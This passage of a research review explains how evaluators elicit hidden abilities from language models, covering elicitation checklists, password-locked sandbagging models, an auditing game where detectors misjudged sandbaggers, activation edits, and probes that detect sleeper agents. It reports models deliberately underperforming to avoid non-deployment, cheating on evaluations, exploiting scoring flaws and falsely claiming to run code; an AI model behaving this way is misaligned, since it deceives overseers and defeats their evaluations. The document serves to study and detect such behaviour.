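Refusals can also hide what a model can do, so developers test a "helpful-only" version, which follows instructions without refusing. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that this is convenient because developers can use the same helpful-only model to test many abilities. Fine-tuning for specific dangerous tasks, by contrast, requires a separate training run for each task.

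### The AI Security Institute's checklist

With so many methods to choose from, two teams could easily get different scores from the same model. The AI Security Institute wrote its elicitation protocol because its own teams' methods were inconsistent and often didn't transfer from one model or task to another. The protocol is a checklist, and its main items fall into a natural order:

1. Set a baseline, such as the model's score with a plain prompt, so that there is something to compare the improved score with.
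2. Decide what kind of analysis the experiment needs.
3. Run a small pilot study before the full experiment.
4. Improve the prompts and the scaffold. Try every prompting technique that might help, check that the model uses its tools properly, and fix any egregious failures.
5. Make sure that no test answers have leaked into the material used for these improvements, and allow for differences between the practice tasks and the test tasks.
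6. Report the results in a standard format, including the techniques that didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

Most of these steps are ordinary good experimental practice, but the fourth is harder to standardise. The institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft", and treats its advice on the more creative parts as norms that will keep changing. It doesn't report how much the checklist raises scores compared with its teams' earlier practice.

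### METR's way of sorting failures

METR (2024) published guidelines that concentrate on what to do when a model fails. Evaluators start by fine-tuning the model to follow instructions and use tools, and give it the best scaffold available. They then work through a set of practice tasks, fixing the most important causes of failure, before they run the test tasks. METR divides the failures into three types:

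| Type of failure | Example | What to do in the final test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spurious | The model refuses, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Fix it and rerun the task, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea | Try to fix it on the practice tasks, then let any remaining failures stand |
| Tradeoff | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Either fix it, or treat it like a real failure |

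METR's guidelines are meant to estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work. Counting a refusal as a success follows from this aim, because a little fine-tuning would probably remove the refusal. But the model might still fail the task without the refusal, so rerunning the task is safer when there is time.

The three types can be hard to tell apart. METR suggests that a spurious failure is one that an attentive person could spot and correct without expert knowledge, and that the error usually goes in the same direction each time. For example, a model that always underestimates the task's difficulty probably has a bad habit, while one that is sometimes too optimistic and sometimes too pessimistic probably has a real weakness in judgement.

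Evaluators then look for signs that the elicitation has gone wrong. Failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation, and so might scores that vary widely on the same task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten. If the model does much better on the practice tasks than on the test, the evaluators may have tuned their scaffold too closely to the practice tasks. METR also recommends running the procedure on a well-understood model to see whether it gives a sensible score.

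Finally, the evaluators read every test run that didn't get full marks and write down why. They also declare that they know of no easy way to raise the score by a lot. Another team can check this claim by trying to get a much higher score. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that UK AISI increasingly reads transcripts too, because a pass rate alone can't show whether better engineering would have helped.

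High scores need checking as well. A model may have memorised the answer or exploited a bug in the scoring. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. METR requires specific evidence of memorisation before excluding a task, because otherwise a developer could dismiss any worryingly high score.

When METR published the guidelines, it called them "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It had not yet run a full evaluation with them or confirmed that failures divide into these three types.

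### What developers report

Developers publish their test results in a document called a system card. For its July 2026 card on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic tested whether the model could run an online influence campaign by itself. The released version refused. The helpful-only version tried but was "well below" the ability needed. The second result is much better evidence about what the model can do, though how much better depends on the tools, token budget and number of attempts the model had. Anthropic also used a helpful-only version to test Claude Mythos 5.1.

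OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that "with the right tools and access" the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. This put Astra at the "Critical" level, the highest on the company's scale for hacking ability. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI used expert-led tests as well as benchmarks. In one evaluation, Astra found new flaws in a browser and combined them to run commands on the host computer.

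A positive finding like this holds up even if the elicitation was imperfect, but a finding of "well below" is harder to interpret without details of the method. When several countries' institutes tested AI agents together, UK AISI noted from earlier exercises that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

### Do different methods reach different abilities?

Rewording a request and supplying tools serve much the same purpose as the follow-up questions and surgical instruments that drew more out of experts. METR's cycle of finding a failure, fixing it and running more tasks also closely resembles how the MYCIN team revised its rules. These comparisons do not appear in any of the sources on model testing.

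If the likeness goes further, something like the differential access hypothesis might hold for models, with each method bringing out abilities that the others miss. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, provide the best evidence on this. They gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, the same five sets of tasks and measured several ways of using extra computing power. The table shows the average gains in percentage points, except that the HealthBench figure for a larger budget is in that test's own points:

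| Benchmark | Larger token budget | Submitting more than one answer | Ten short attempts instead of one long one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |

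In the last column, the same total number of tokens is split among ten separate attempts. Splitting the tokens helped far more than anything else on medical questions, while a larger token budget did almost nothing. For advanced mathematics, the reverse was true. An evaluator who tried only one method would have misjudged what the model could do in at least one subject.

The FrontierMath results come from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The first column starts from each benchmark's usual budget, which was already as high as 16 million tokens for SWE-Bench Pro. When UK AISI started from one million tokens instead, raising the budget to ten million improved performance on the two programming benchmarks by about 25 percent.

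The gains from extra answers also depend on whether someone can tell which answers are right. In half the runs, the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting more answers added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Programmers can often get similar feedback by running their code, but someone with an open-ended research question usually can't. Even without feedback, a task counted as solved if any submitted answer was right. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, so a user who took the last answer would have seen less benefit.

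The table shows that different methods suit different kinds of task, but it doesn't quite show that they draw out different abilities, because a second run with the same method might also have solved some new tasks. The archaeologists' sessions at Nottingham left the same question open. To answer it, researchers would have to record which individual tasks each method solved and compare them with the tasks solved by repeating one method.

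The best method also changes as models improve. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all solved fewer problems with ten short attempts than with one long attempt. An evaluator who chose short attempts because they had helped older models would have underestimated these three.

### Did training reveal the ability or teach it?

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) tested models with deliberately hidden abilities and found that fine-tuning revealed those abilities better than prompting did, so evaluators have good reason to use it. But when a model fails a task before fine-tuning and passes it afterwards, the training examples may have taught it to do the task.

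*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines a model's "accessible support" as everything the model can practically produce within a given budget. The paper calls training elicitation if it makes something already in this set more likely, and creation if it enlarges the set.

A large improvement can come from elicitation alone. In one common kind of training, the developer rewards good answers while keeping the model close to its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

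old probability × e^(*R*/*β*)

where *R* is the answer's reward and a larger *β* keeps the model closer to the original. Suppose a model gives the right answer 2 percent of the time and a wrong one 98 percent of the time, so the wrong answer is 49 times as likely. If the right answer's reward is higher by 3.9*β*, its odds rise by a factor of e^3.9, or about 49, and the two answers become equally likely. If the reward is higher by 7.8*β*, the model gives the right answer about 98 percent of the time. The score has gone from 2 to 98 percent, yet the model could already produce that answer once in every 50 tries.

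By this formula, an answer with a probability of zero would stay at zero. But language models give nearly every string of words some tiny probability, so Li and Liu tie their definition to a budget. An answer that turns up once in 50 tries is within easy reach, unlike one that turns up once in a trillion. Because budgets differ, the same training could count as elicitation for a well-funded team and creation for an amateur. Evaluators can apply the idea by running the original model many times before they fine-tune it. If the original model succeeds even once, and not by a lucky guess, the training didn't create the ability.

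If the original model never succeeds, its score can't settle the matter. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a hidden ability and a missing one can produce the same score before training and the same improvement after it. They propose measuring how much the model had to learn on the way. Before each training example, the evaluator records how badly the model predicts the answer, in bits. The total is

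excess description length = sum over all examples of (*ℓ* − *L*)

where *ℓ* is the model's error on an example just before training on it, and *L* is the finished model's average error on new examples.

Suppose two models start by guessing at yes-or-no questions, a loss of 1 bit per question, and both end at 0.1 bits. One drops to 0.1 after a single example, so its total loss above that final level is 0.9 bits. The other improves steadily over 1,000 examples, with an average excess of 0.45 bits, so its total is 450 bits. Their scores before and after training are identical, but the second model took in 500 times as much information.

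Experiments support the idea that revealing an ability takes much less information than teaching one. *Bits That Count* (2026) found a difference of orders of magnitude, and a single training example was sometimes enough to bring out much of a model's best performance. Controlled experiments showed that the difference depended on whether the model already had relevant knowledge. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), researchers changed only 10 to 100 of a language model's parameters, chosen at random, and closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one.

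Evaluators can limit the training to a few examples or a few parameters and see whether the ability still appears. If it does, that is good evidence, but not proof, that the model already had the ability. Donoway and colleagues show that one example can remove a lot of uncertainty about a rule, so a model might learn a simple new rule from it. An early improvement may also mean only that the model has learned the right format for its answers.

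Evaluators can also test the model on held-out tasks, which they keep out of the training data, as another control. If fine-tuning helps only with near copies of the training tasks, the model may have memorised their solutions, but memorisation is unlikely to explain improvement on quite different tasks. Even so, fine-tuning can teach a new skill that transfers to other problems, so this control can't show that the model had the ability before fine-tuning.

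To check whether training revealed an ability or taught it, evaluators can give the same training to a comparison model they believe lacks the ability. If the comparison model improves just as much, the training probably taught it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, used this control to look for unwanted behaviour. An earlier study had found that Gemma 3 expresses apparent distress in long conversations, while two models of similar size don't. Kane and colleagues trained all three on examples of distress. When they updated only 15 to 25 percent of the trainable parameters, Gemma showed about as much distress as it did after full training, but the other two fell well short of their own fully trained levels.

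Kane and colleagues also compared different behaviours in a single open model, Qwen3.6. A large search had found prompts that make the model claim it ran code when it hadn't, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. They trained the model on examples of each behaviour, updating 5 percent of the trainable parameters. On the false claims about code, it reached 64 percent of the level it reached with full training, and on the other two behaviours it reached 0 percent. The difference disappeared when they updated all the parameters, because the model then learned all three behaviours. It also disappeared when they updated too few for the model to learn anything.

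These experiments test what a model tends to do, and the method may work less well for finding what a model is able to do. Any of these models can write an angry reply, whether or not it tends to, but a model may be unable to write a working computer attack however often it tries. Kane and colleagues also haven't compared their method with others in a realistic audit. Still, a comparison model provides the same kind of check as Burton and colleagues' test on people who knew nothing about a subject.

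## How well do these methods recover an ability that has been deliberately hidden?

When researchers hide an ability in a model, fine-tuning usually brings most of it back, sometimes after a single worked example. Telling which models are hiding something is much harder. In a blind test in 2025, even a team that could train the models judged only two out of five correctly. Researchers built or prompted the concealment in all of these experiments, so the results may not carry over to a model that hides an ability without researchers causing it to.

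### Experts who held back

Knowledge engineers sometimes had to question experts who could have explained their work but didn't want to. On the early academic projects, the expert belonged to the team and got credit in its papers. Vlaanderen's *Automated Knowledge Acquisition for Expert Systems* (1990) describes how this changed in the 1980s, when companies began building programs meant to replace their experts, at least in part. Experts who stood to lose their jobs or some prestige had little reason to help.

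Engineers mostly responded by trying to win the expert over. Vlaanderen recommends showing experts a working prototype early and letting them work with the program directly, so that they feel they are building it. D'Agapeyeff saw the relationship as a bargain in which the expert gave up some know-how in return for becoming a full partner in an interesting project. If the bargain broke down, a company could send a different engineer or find a keener expert, even a less skilled one. He had never met an expert who refused to share, but he thought a project would very probably fail if managers had ordered the expert to take part.

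Lightfoot (1999) was less optimistic in *Expert knowledge acquisition and the unwilling expert*, which complained that the literature generally assumed willing experts and suggested that unwillingness might be one reason most expert-system projects failed. It is hard to say who was right, because nobody had a complete list of what the expert knew to compare with the interviews. An expert who quietly kept back a few rules would have seemed cooperative to d'Agapeyeff and left the same gaps as one who couldn't put those rules into words.

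### Planting an ability in order to look for it

Sandbagging is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. A developer could train a model to sandbag in order to fool an auditor, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' high emissions. A developer could also cause sandbagging by accident, by trying to remove a dangerous ability but only hiding it. Or a model might sandbag in pursuit of some goal.

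With an ordinary model, evaluators have the same problem as d'Agapeyeff, because they don't know how much there is to find. Researchers get round this with model organisms, which are models they have deliberately trained to have a known flaw or hidden ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, introduced a kind that performs a task well only when the prompt contains a password, and otherwise imitates a much weaker model. The researchers then try to bring the ability back without the password, and score the attempt:

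recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) ÷ (score with the password − locked score)

Suppose a model scores 30 percent when locked, 80 percent with the password, and 70 percent after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning has recovered 40 of the 50 hidden points, or 80 percent of them. With an ordinary model, there would be no password score for comparison, so the rise from 30 to 70 would look like a success and evaluators wouldn't know that it had missed ten points.

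Greenblatt and colleagues locked small models on tasks such as writing code, solving maths problems and answering multiple-choice questions. On tasks with long answers, training on one good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Training on one set of problems also unlocked other sets, even those locked with a different password.

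The quality of the examples mattered a great deal. On most tasks, four good examples worked almost as well as 512, but examples that were often wrong never recovered the full ability, however many were used. This seriously limits dangerous-capability evaluations, because a model's hidden ability could exceed anything a person can demonstrate.

Evaluators who can't write a good answer may still recognise one, and can then use reinforcement learning to reward the model's better attempts. Ryd and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, tried this with supervisors weaker than the model on maths, graduate-level science and competitive programming. They first trained the model on the supervisor's own answers and then used reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb* reports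 that this recovered 88 to 99 percent of full performance, even with a very weak supervisor. Training on the supervisor's answers got the model to start trying correct answers, which reinforcement learning could then reward. Without that first step, reinforcement learning almost always taught the model to exploit flaws in the scoring.

According to a summary from MATS, a research training programme, the method depends on the model being unable to tell training from normal use. Otherwise the model can do well in training and underperform again afterwards. That would be a failure for a developer who wants good work from the model, but it matters less to an evaluator who only wants to know whether the ability exists, because the high scores during training would already have revealed it.

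*The Elicitation Game* included some locked models that were harder to unlock than Greenblatt's. In its experiments, prompting could recover hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on code, according to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026). An evaluator who had tested prompting only on multiple-choice questions would have trusted it too much.

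### Picking out the models that are hiding something

In those experiments, everyone knew which models had a hidden ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (December 2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues withheld that information from the testers. One team prepared two sets of five models, with two models sandbagging in each set. A second team of three or four people had to find the sandbagging models.

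The first set was a practice round with simple models. The detecting team caught one sandbagger, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused no harmless model. The second set was designed to be much harder. The team spent up to 160 person-hours on it without training the models, and then had another 80 hours in which training was allowed. The table shows how likely the team thought it was that each model was sandbagging:

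| Model | Was it sandbagging? | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cedar | Yes, on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes, on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

Before training, the team got only Oak right, and declared Cedar "the only model that should be deployed". (The percentages probably overstate the team's confidence, because winning the game required a figure of at least 90 percent for each sandbagger.)

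The harmless models had quirks that made innocent mistakes look deliberate. An automated transcript reader flagged Baobab's score of 49.9 percent as suspicious because it was so close to half. Yew was a small model that the other team had made to look bigger, so the detectors expected it to do better and suspected that its failures were deliberate. Prompting also misled the detectors, who had hoped that a change of prompt would help sandbaggers much more than harmless models. Even apparently unrelated text sometimes raised a harmless model's score.

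Training worked far better. When the detecting team fine-tuned Cedar on one correct solution written by a stronger model, its scores rose above the level it reached with its password. The team ran out of time to train Yew at all, or to train Oak on the hacking tasks. When the researchers trained Oak on those tasks after the game, its score rose by about 35 percentage points.

Oak's password, however, raised its score on those tasks by only 13 points, so the training did more than undo the lock. Baobab, which was hiding nothing, gained 10 points on difficult science questions from the same kind of training. A large rise after fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the test tasks whether or not they suspect sandbagging. This is sensible advice for measuring danger, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to trust the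 model.

Asking the model directly doesn't settle that either. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to several models. The ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B, from which the other team had made Cedar and Oak, wrongly answered yes to three of them, including one about sandbagging on hacking tasks, which Oak actually does. A smaller Llama model wrongly answered yes to six questions, while three ordinary models from other families made no such errors.

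The game had one detecting team and ten models, and both sandbaggers in the harder round came from the same original model. This is too little evidence to estimate how often such a team would succeed, but it does show that a competent team can do worse than chance.

### Recovering an ability by editing internal activity

Several groups in 2026 tried to recover hidden abilities without retraining the model. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and its activity at each layer is a long list of numbers. Le and colleagues recorded this activity with and without the password and took the average difference between the two. The difference defines a direction, *v*, along which the honest and locked states lie far apart. While the locked model was answering, they moved its activity to the honest position along that direction:

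new *h* = *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v* + *tv*

Here *h* is the activity at one layer, *h*·*v* is its current position along the direction *v*, and *t* is its usual position along *v* when the model is honest. The edit changes *h* only along *v*.

In one small model, the activity was at −28 in the locked state and +68 in the honest state. Moving it toward the honest value made little difference until about 61 percent of the way, or roughly +31, when accuracy jumped. Setting it to 0, which amounts to deleting the signal, fell short of this threshold and recovered only 26 percent of the hidden performance. Le and colleagues think this explains why *The Elicitation Game* found that editing activity didn't work, since its edits pushed the activity in a direction without setting it to the honest value.

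Le and colleagues' edit recovered 94 to 101 percent of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions across eleven password-locked models, about the same as fine-tuning. (A figure above 100 means the edited model scored slightly higher than it did with the password.) Adding random noise to the model, which other researchers had proposed as a way to expose sandbagging, failed on all eleven. They also tested models released with *The Elicitation Game*, and recovered 99 and 94 percent on two versions of Mistral but only 44 percent on Gemma 2. On code, the edit worked for three models specialised in programming but was unreliable on a general one.

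The edit reportedly matches fine-tuning, but it requires a record of the model being honest, which the researchers got for the eleven models by using the password. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned without the password, as an outside evaluator would have to. Other evidence of honest behaviour could replace the password, and as few as two to five pairs of honest and sandbagging answers were enough to find the direction. A direction found with school science questions also recovered hidden knowledge about hazardous subjects. An evaluator might therefore be able to use harmless questions, but only if the model sometimes underperforms on those too.

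In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026), the same three researchers, Tan, Le and Williams-King, asked where in the model a single edit would be enough to recover the hidden ability. In their account, early layers write a signal to sandbag, and a later layer reads it and produces a wrong answer. Erasing the signal works only after the model has written it for the last time and before it produces the answer. Editing one layer recovered the ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96 percent.

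It failed at every layer on a harder kind of lock, which disrupts the activity in many layers at once. Tan and colleagues opened that lock by replaying stored activity from a prompt containing the password. The exact wording of the password mattered little, but they still needed a prompt that made the model answer honestly.

*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) borrows an idea from brain research to study attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another. Niyigaba and colleagues looked at which heads' activity varied together in four models, first under honest instructions and then under instructions to underperform. When the models were told to underperform, groups of heads that normally worked together became less closely linked in all 16 comparisons.

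They then switched off the heads that had lost the most links. This recovered more of the hidden performance than switching off the same number of heads at random, and lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points. The gain varied by model. The method needs an honest run for comparison. The four models were also only following an instruction to do badly, which may be easier to undo than underperformance learned in training.

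### Are artificial locks too easy to open?

Taylor and colleagues warn that a hidden ability may be easier to recover from a password-locked model than from one that sandbags because of its own goals or reasoning. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* provides some evidence for this. Researchers instructed models to sandbag, then trained them to perform well again. This worked only because the training made the models generally worse at following instructions. A model that underperformed for its own reasons would have no such instruction to ignore. The researchers had also tried training models to sandbag without instructions, but weak methods were enough to recover the hidden abilities.

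Le and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each produced sandbagging with a different direction in the model's activity, and an edit based on one direction did not work on sandbagging produced by another method. Sandbagging that arose naturally could have yet another direction, and an evaluator would have to find it without a password.

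One reply is to study less artificial locks. Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model to answer wrongly whenever the context suggested a test, with no fixed password. Their edit still recovered about 99 percent of the hidden performance. But the model's sandbagging was crude. It normally answered 85 percent of questions correctly, but only 4 percent when it detected a test. Guessing among four options would get about 25 percent right, so a score of 4 percent makes the sandbagging easy to spot.

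Neuropsychologists use the same sign to catch people who fake an impairment, because someone who scores worse than chance must know the right answers to avoid them. But the sign is often absent. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes an earlier pilot in which researchers told small models to underperform, and none of the 12 cases fell significantly below chance.

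Another reply is to test the methods on harder models. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) argues that success on a model whose hidden knowledge is easy to extract is weak evidence that a method works. The team has released a model that resists prompting much better than earlier ones.

Natural sandbagging could also be easier to catch. A model that works out that it should underperform may write this down in its reasoning, whereas a model that researchers have trained to underperform doesn't need to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on AI scheming, describes an experiment in which researchers told a model that it would not be deployed if it got more than half its answers right. The model did worse than it had without the warning, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. In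 *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), models that had not been trained to deceive wrote in their reasoning that they would sandbag on a coding task, but then wrote correct code.

These models had a reason to underperform only because the researchers put one in the prompt. This setup is closer to naturally occurring sandbagging than a password lock is, but the experiments can't show how often models would sandbag without such a prompt, or whether they would still write down their reasons. In Google's training run, the share of shortcuts that a model left out of its reasoning more than tripled, which is a good reason not to count on models writing down their reasons.

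## What can be done with a model that could not be done with an expert?

An evaluator can copy a model, ask it the same question thousands of times, retrain it, and record what happens inside it while it answers, which nobody could do with a human expert. Researchers looking inside models have found facts that the models store but almost never output, and have extracted new ideas from a chess program that plays better than any human. Looking inside a model works much better for single facts than for abilities that take many steps.

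### Fresh copies and repeated questions

Questioning experts changes them, which made the archaeologists' second sessions at Nottingham hard to interpret. With a model, evaluators can try each method on a copy that has no memory of the other sessions. They can also repeat a question until they know how often each answer comes up, whereas an expert would remember their earlier answers.

Developers often save versions of a model from earlier in its training, so researchers can compare it before and after it acquired a skill. They can't go back and interview a surgeon from the time when she still had to think about each step. These advantages depend on access, however, and an outside evaluator who can only send prompts to a model can repeat questions but can't examine its internals.

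### Reading a model's activity with a probe

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity. To build one that predicts whether an answer is correct, researchers run the model on many questions paired with right and wrong answers. They label each pair and record the list of numbers that one layer produces. The simplest probe gives each number a weight and adds up the results:

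probability that the answer is correct = *σ*(*w*·*h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the recorded activity, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and *σ* is a function that turns any total into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the predictions fit the labels, but leaves the model unchanged. The researchers then test the probe on questions it wasn't trained on.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an even simpler version that detected a "sleeper agent", a model trained to switch to harmful behaviour when it sees a trigger, such as the year 2024. Researchers took the model's average activity on prompts such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes", and subtracted its average activity when the answer was "no". The resulting direction separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones with an AUC above 0.99, where 0.5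 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The examples used to find the direction included neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. But researchers had planted this behaviour, and it may have been unusually easy to detect, because the model's activity on triggered and ordinary prompts differed so much that many other directions would also have separated them.

### Facts that a model holds but doesn't produce

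Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used probes to test whether models hold more facts than they express. They first needed a definition of knowledge that would work for both a model's outputs and its internal activity. For each question, they paired every correct answer with every incorrect one and calculated

*K* = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

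The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe. By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its internal activity gives a clearly higher *K* than any score based on its outputs.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, which is a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, so the question is harder than it looks. There were two correct answers (Volvo and Volvo Buses) and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs. The model Gemma 2 9B did as follows:

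| How the answers were scored | Pairs in the right order |
| --- | --- |
| Probability of producing the answer | 3 of 8 |
| The same, adjusted for the answer's length | 2 of 8 |
| Probability of saying "True" when asked if the answer is correct | 5 of 8 |
| Probe | 8 of 8 |

The full study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it had never come up. The probe gave a higher *K* than the best output score for every model and every kind of question. On average it was 40 percent higher, equivalent to a rise from 0.5 to 0.7. The gap ranged from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma.

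For 9 percent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, though the model never produced it in 1,000 tries. The figure was 7.2 percent under stricter conditions, one of which was that the model gave the correct answer a probability below 1 percent. An evaluator who relied on repeated tries would have concluded that the model lacked these facts.

However, the models had to answer straight away. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that letting a model reason first can help it recall simple facts that it could practically never recall otherwise, partly because writing down related facts helps it reach the right one. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that models had stored but failed to recall directly, and only 5 to 15 percent of the facts they had not stored. An evaluator could probably get many of these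 hidden facts from a current reasoning model just by allowing it more tokens.

### Is the probe necessary?

Even without extra reasoning, a model's output probabilities may show most of what a probe can. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a very small model whether conclusions followed from their premises. It answered YES to all 1,200 problems, half of which had invalid conclusions, so its accuracy was 50 percent. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, but the gap between the model's probabilities for YES and NO did nearly as well, at 0.89. The model always favoured YES, but usually by less when the conclusion was invalid. Either moving the cut-off for a YES or putting four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 81 percent. In a larger model, the probe's advantage in AUC shrank to 0.008.

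This criticism only partly applies to Gekhman and colleagues' result, because they also compared their probe with output probabilities, and *K* depends only on the order of the answers, so a badly placed cut-off doesn't affect it. Still, evaluators should check the output probabilities before concluding that something is hidden. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding internal activity to information from the outputs improved error detection by only 0.002 to 0.06 on the same scale.

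A probe may also pick up something other than the model's own knowledge. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues) found that, on standard tests, a probe on a model's own activity was no better at predicting whether that model would be right than a probe on a different model's activity. Both probes may have detected only which questions were easy. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) found that internal activity mainly reflects whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether the answer is true, so some false answers produce much the same activity as true ones.

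Probes could still help distinguish a hidden ability from a missing one, which test scores can't do. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, showed models the right answer among decoys and read from their activity which one they recognised. The recognition signal stayed strong when a model hid an answer it knew, but after researchers removed the knowledge, the signal fell to the level of a question the model had never been able to answer.

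### Does the model use what the probe finds?

The main objection to probes is that information can be present in a model's activity without affecting what the model does (Belinkov, *Probing Classifiers*, 2021). For instance, it might be left over from an earlier stage of processing. A powerful enough probe can also work out the answer on its own from unrelated patterns.

Researchers check for this second problem with a control task, in which they give the examples random labels and train the same kind of probe on them. If this kind of probe scores 90 percent on the real labels and 85 percent on the random ones, most of its success may come from its ability to fit patterns. If the score on the random labels is only 50 percent, the information is more likely to be in the model.

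To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the information and observe the effect on the model. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed the information a probe relied on and measured how much worse the model did at its task. They found that how well a probe could read a property was not correlated with how much the property mattered to the task. The simplest way to remove information like this is the edit that Le and colleagues used on sandbagging models, with the target position set to zero.

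Removing information can make it seem more or less important to the model than it is. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) notes that removal may leave some of the information behind, or damage other information that the model needs. If performance doesn't change, the model may also have a second copy elsewhere. Researchers can therefore also try a swap, in which they record the part of the activity that the probe reads while the model processes one input, insert it while the model processes another, and check whether the output shifts to match.

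Sometimes a probe gives informative readings, but removing the information it detects has no selective effect. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes such a case in the model BAGEL and attributes it to the information being entangled with the model's general abilities.

Gekhman and colleagues' probe showed that the models' activity distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but not that the models could use this difference to choose an answer. Someone with access to a model's internals could use it for them, by generating many answers and keeping the one the probe scores highest. In their study, this raised average accuracy only from 21.2 to 23.7 percent. Accuracy would have reached 32.0 percent if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

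### When does a network have tacit knowledge?

Whether a model uses its information also matters for deciding when it knows something at all. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, takes up the philosopher Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge. Davies was interested in rules that guide a system's behaviour even though the system contains no readable statement of them, whereas Polanyi was interested in what people can't say. Tacit knowledge in Davies's sense requires less than MYCIN had, since anyone could look up RULE036. But it requires more than behaving as if one followed a rule, because very different internal processes can produce the same behaviour.

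Davies set three conditions. First, the system's inputs and outputs must mean something, which is easy to grant for a language model. Second, a single internal process must handle all the inputs that express the same fact. Third, those inputs must share some property that leads them to that process. Davies thought neural networks would fail the third condition, because a network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the representations don't have to be identical. Language models place words with similar meanings close together, which may be enough for the same process to handle them.

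The second condition separates knowledge from memorised sentences, and researchers can test it by editing a model. Budding's main evidence is a 2022 study by Meng and colleagues, who changed single facts inside an early language model. The edits mostly carried over to paraphrases and left unrelated facts unchanged. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Berlin, for example, the model might write that a person walking to the tower passes the Brandenburg Gate. If the model had memorised each sentence about the tower separately, changing one should not have changed the others.

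Budding calls the evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over or affected unrelated facts. A later study found that edits in other parts of the network worked about as well, so a successful edit doesn't prove that the fact was stored where the edit was made. The test is still useful to an evaluator, because a model that has only memorised a procedure is likely to fail when the circumstances change.

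### Learning chess from AlphaZero

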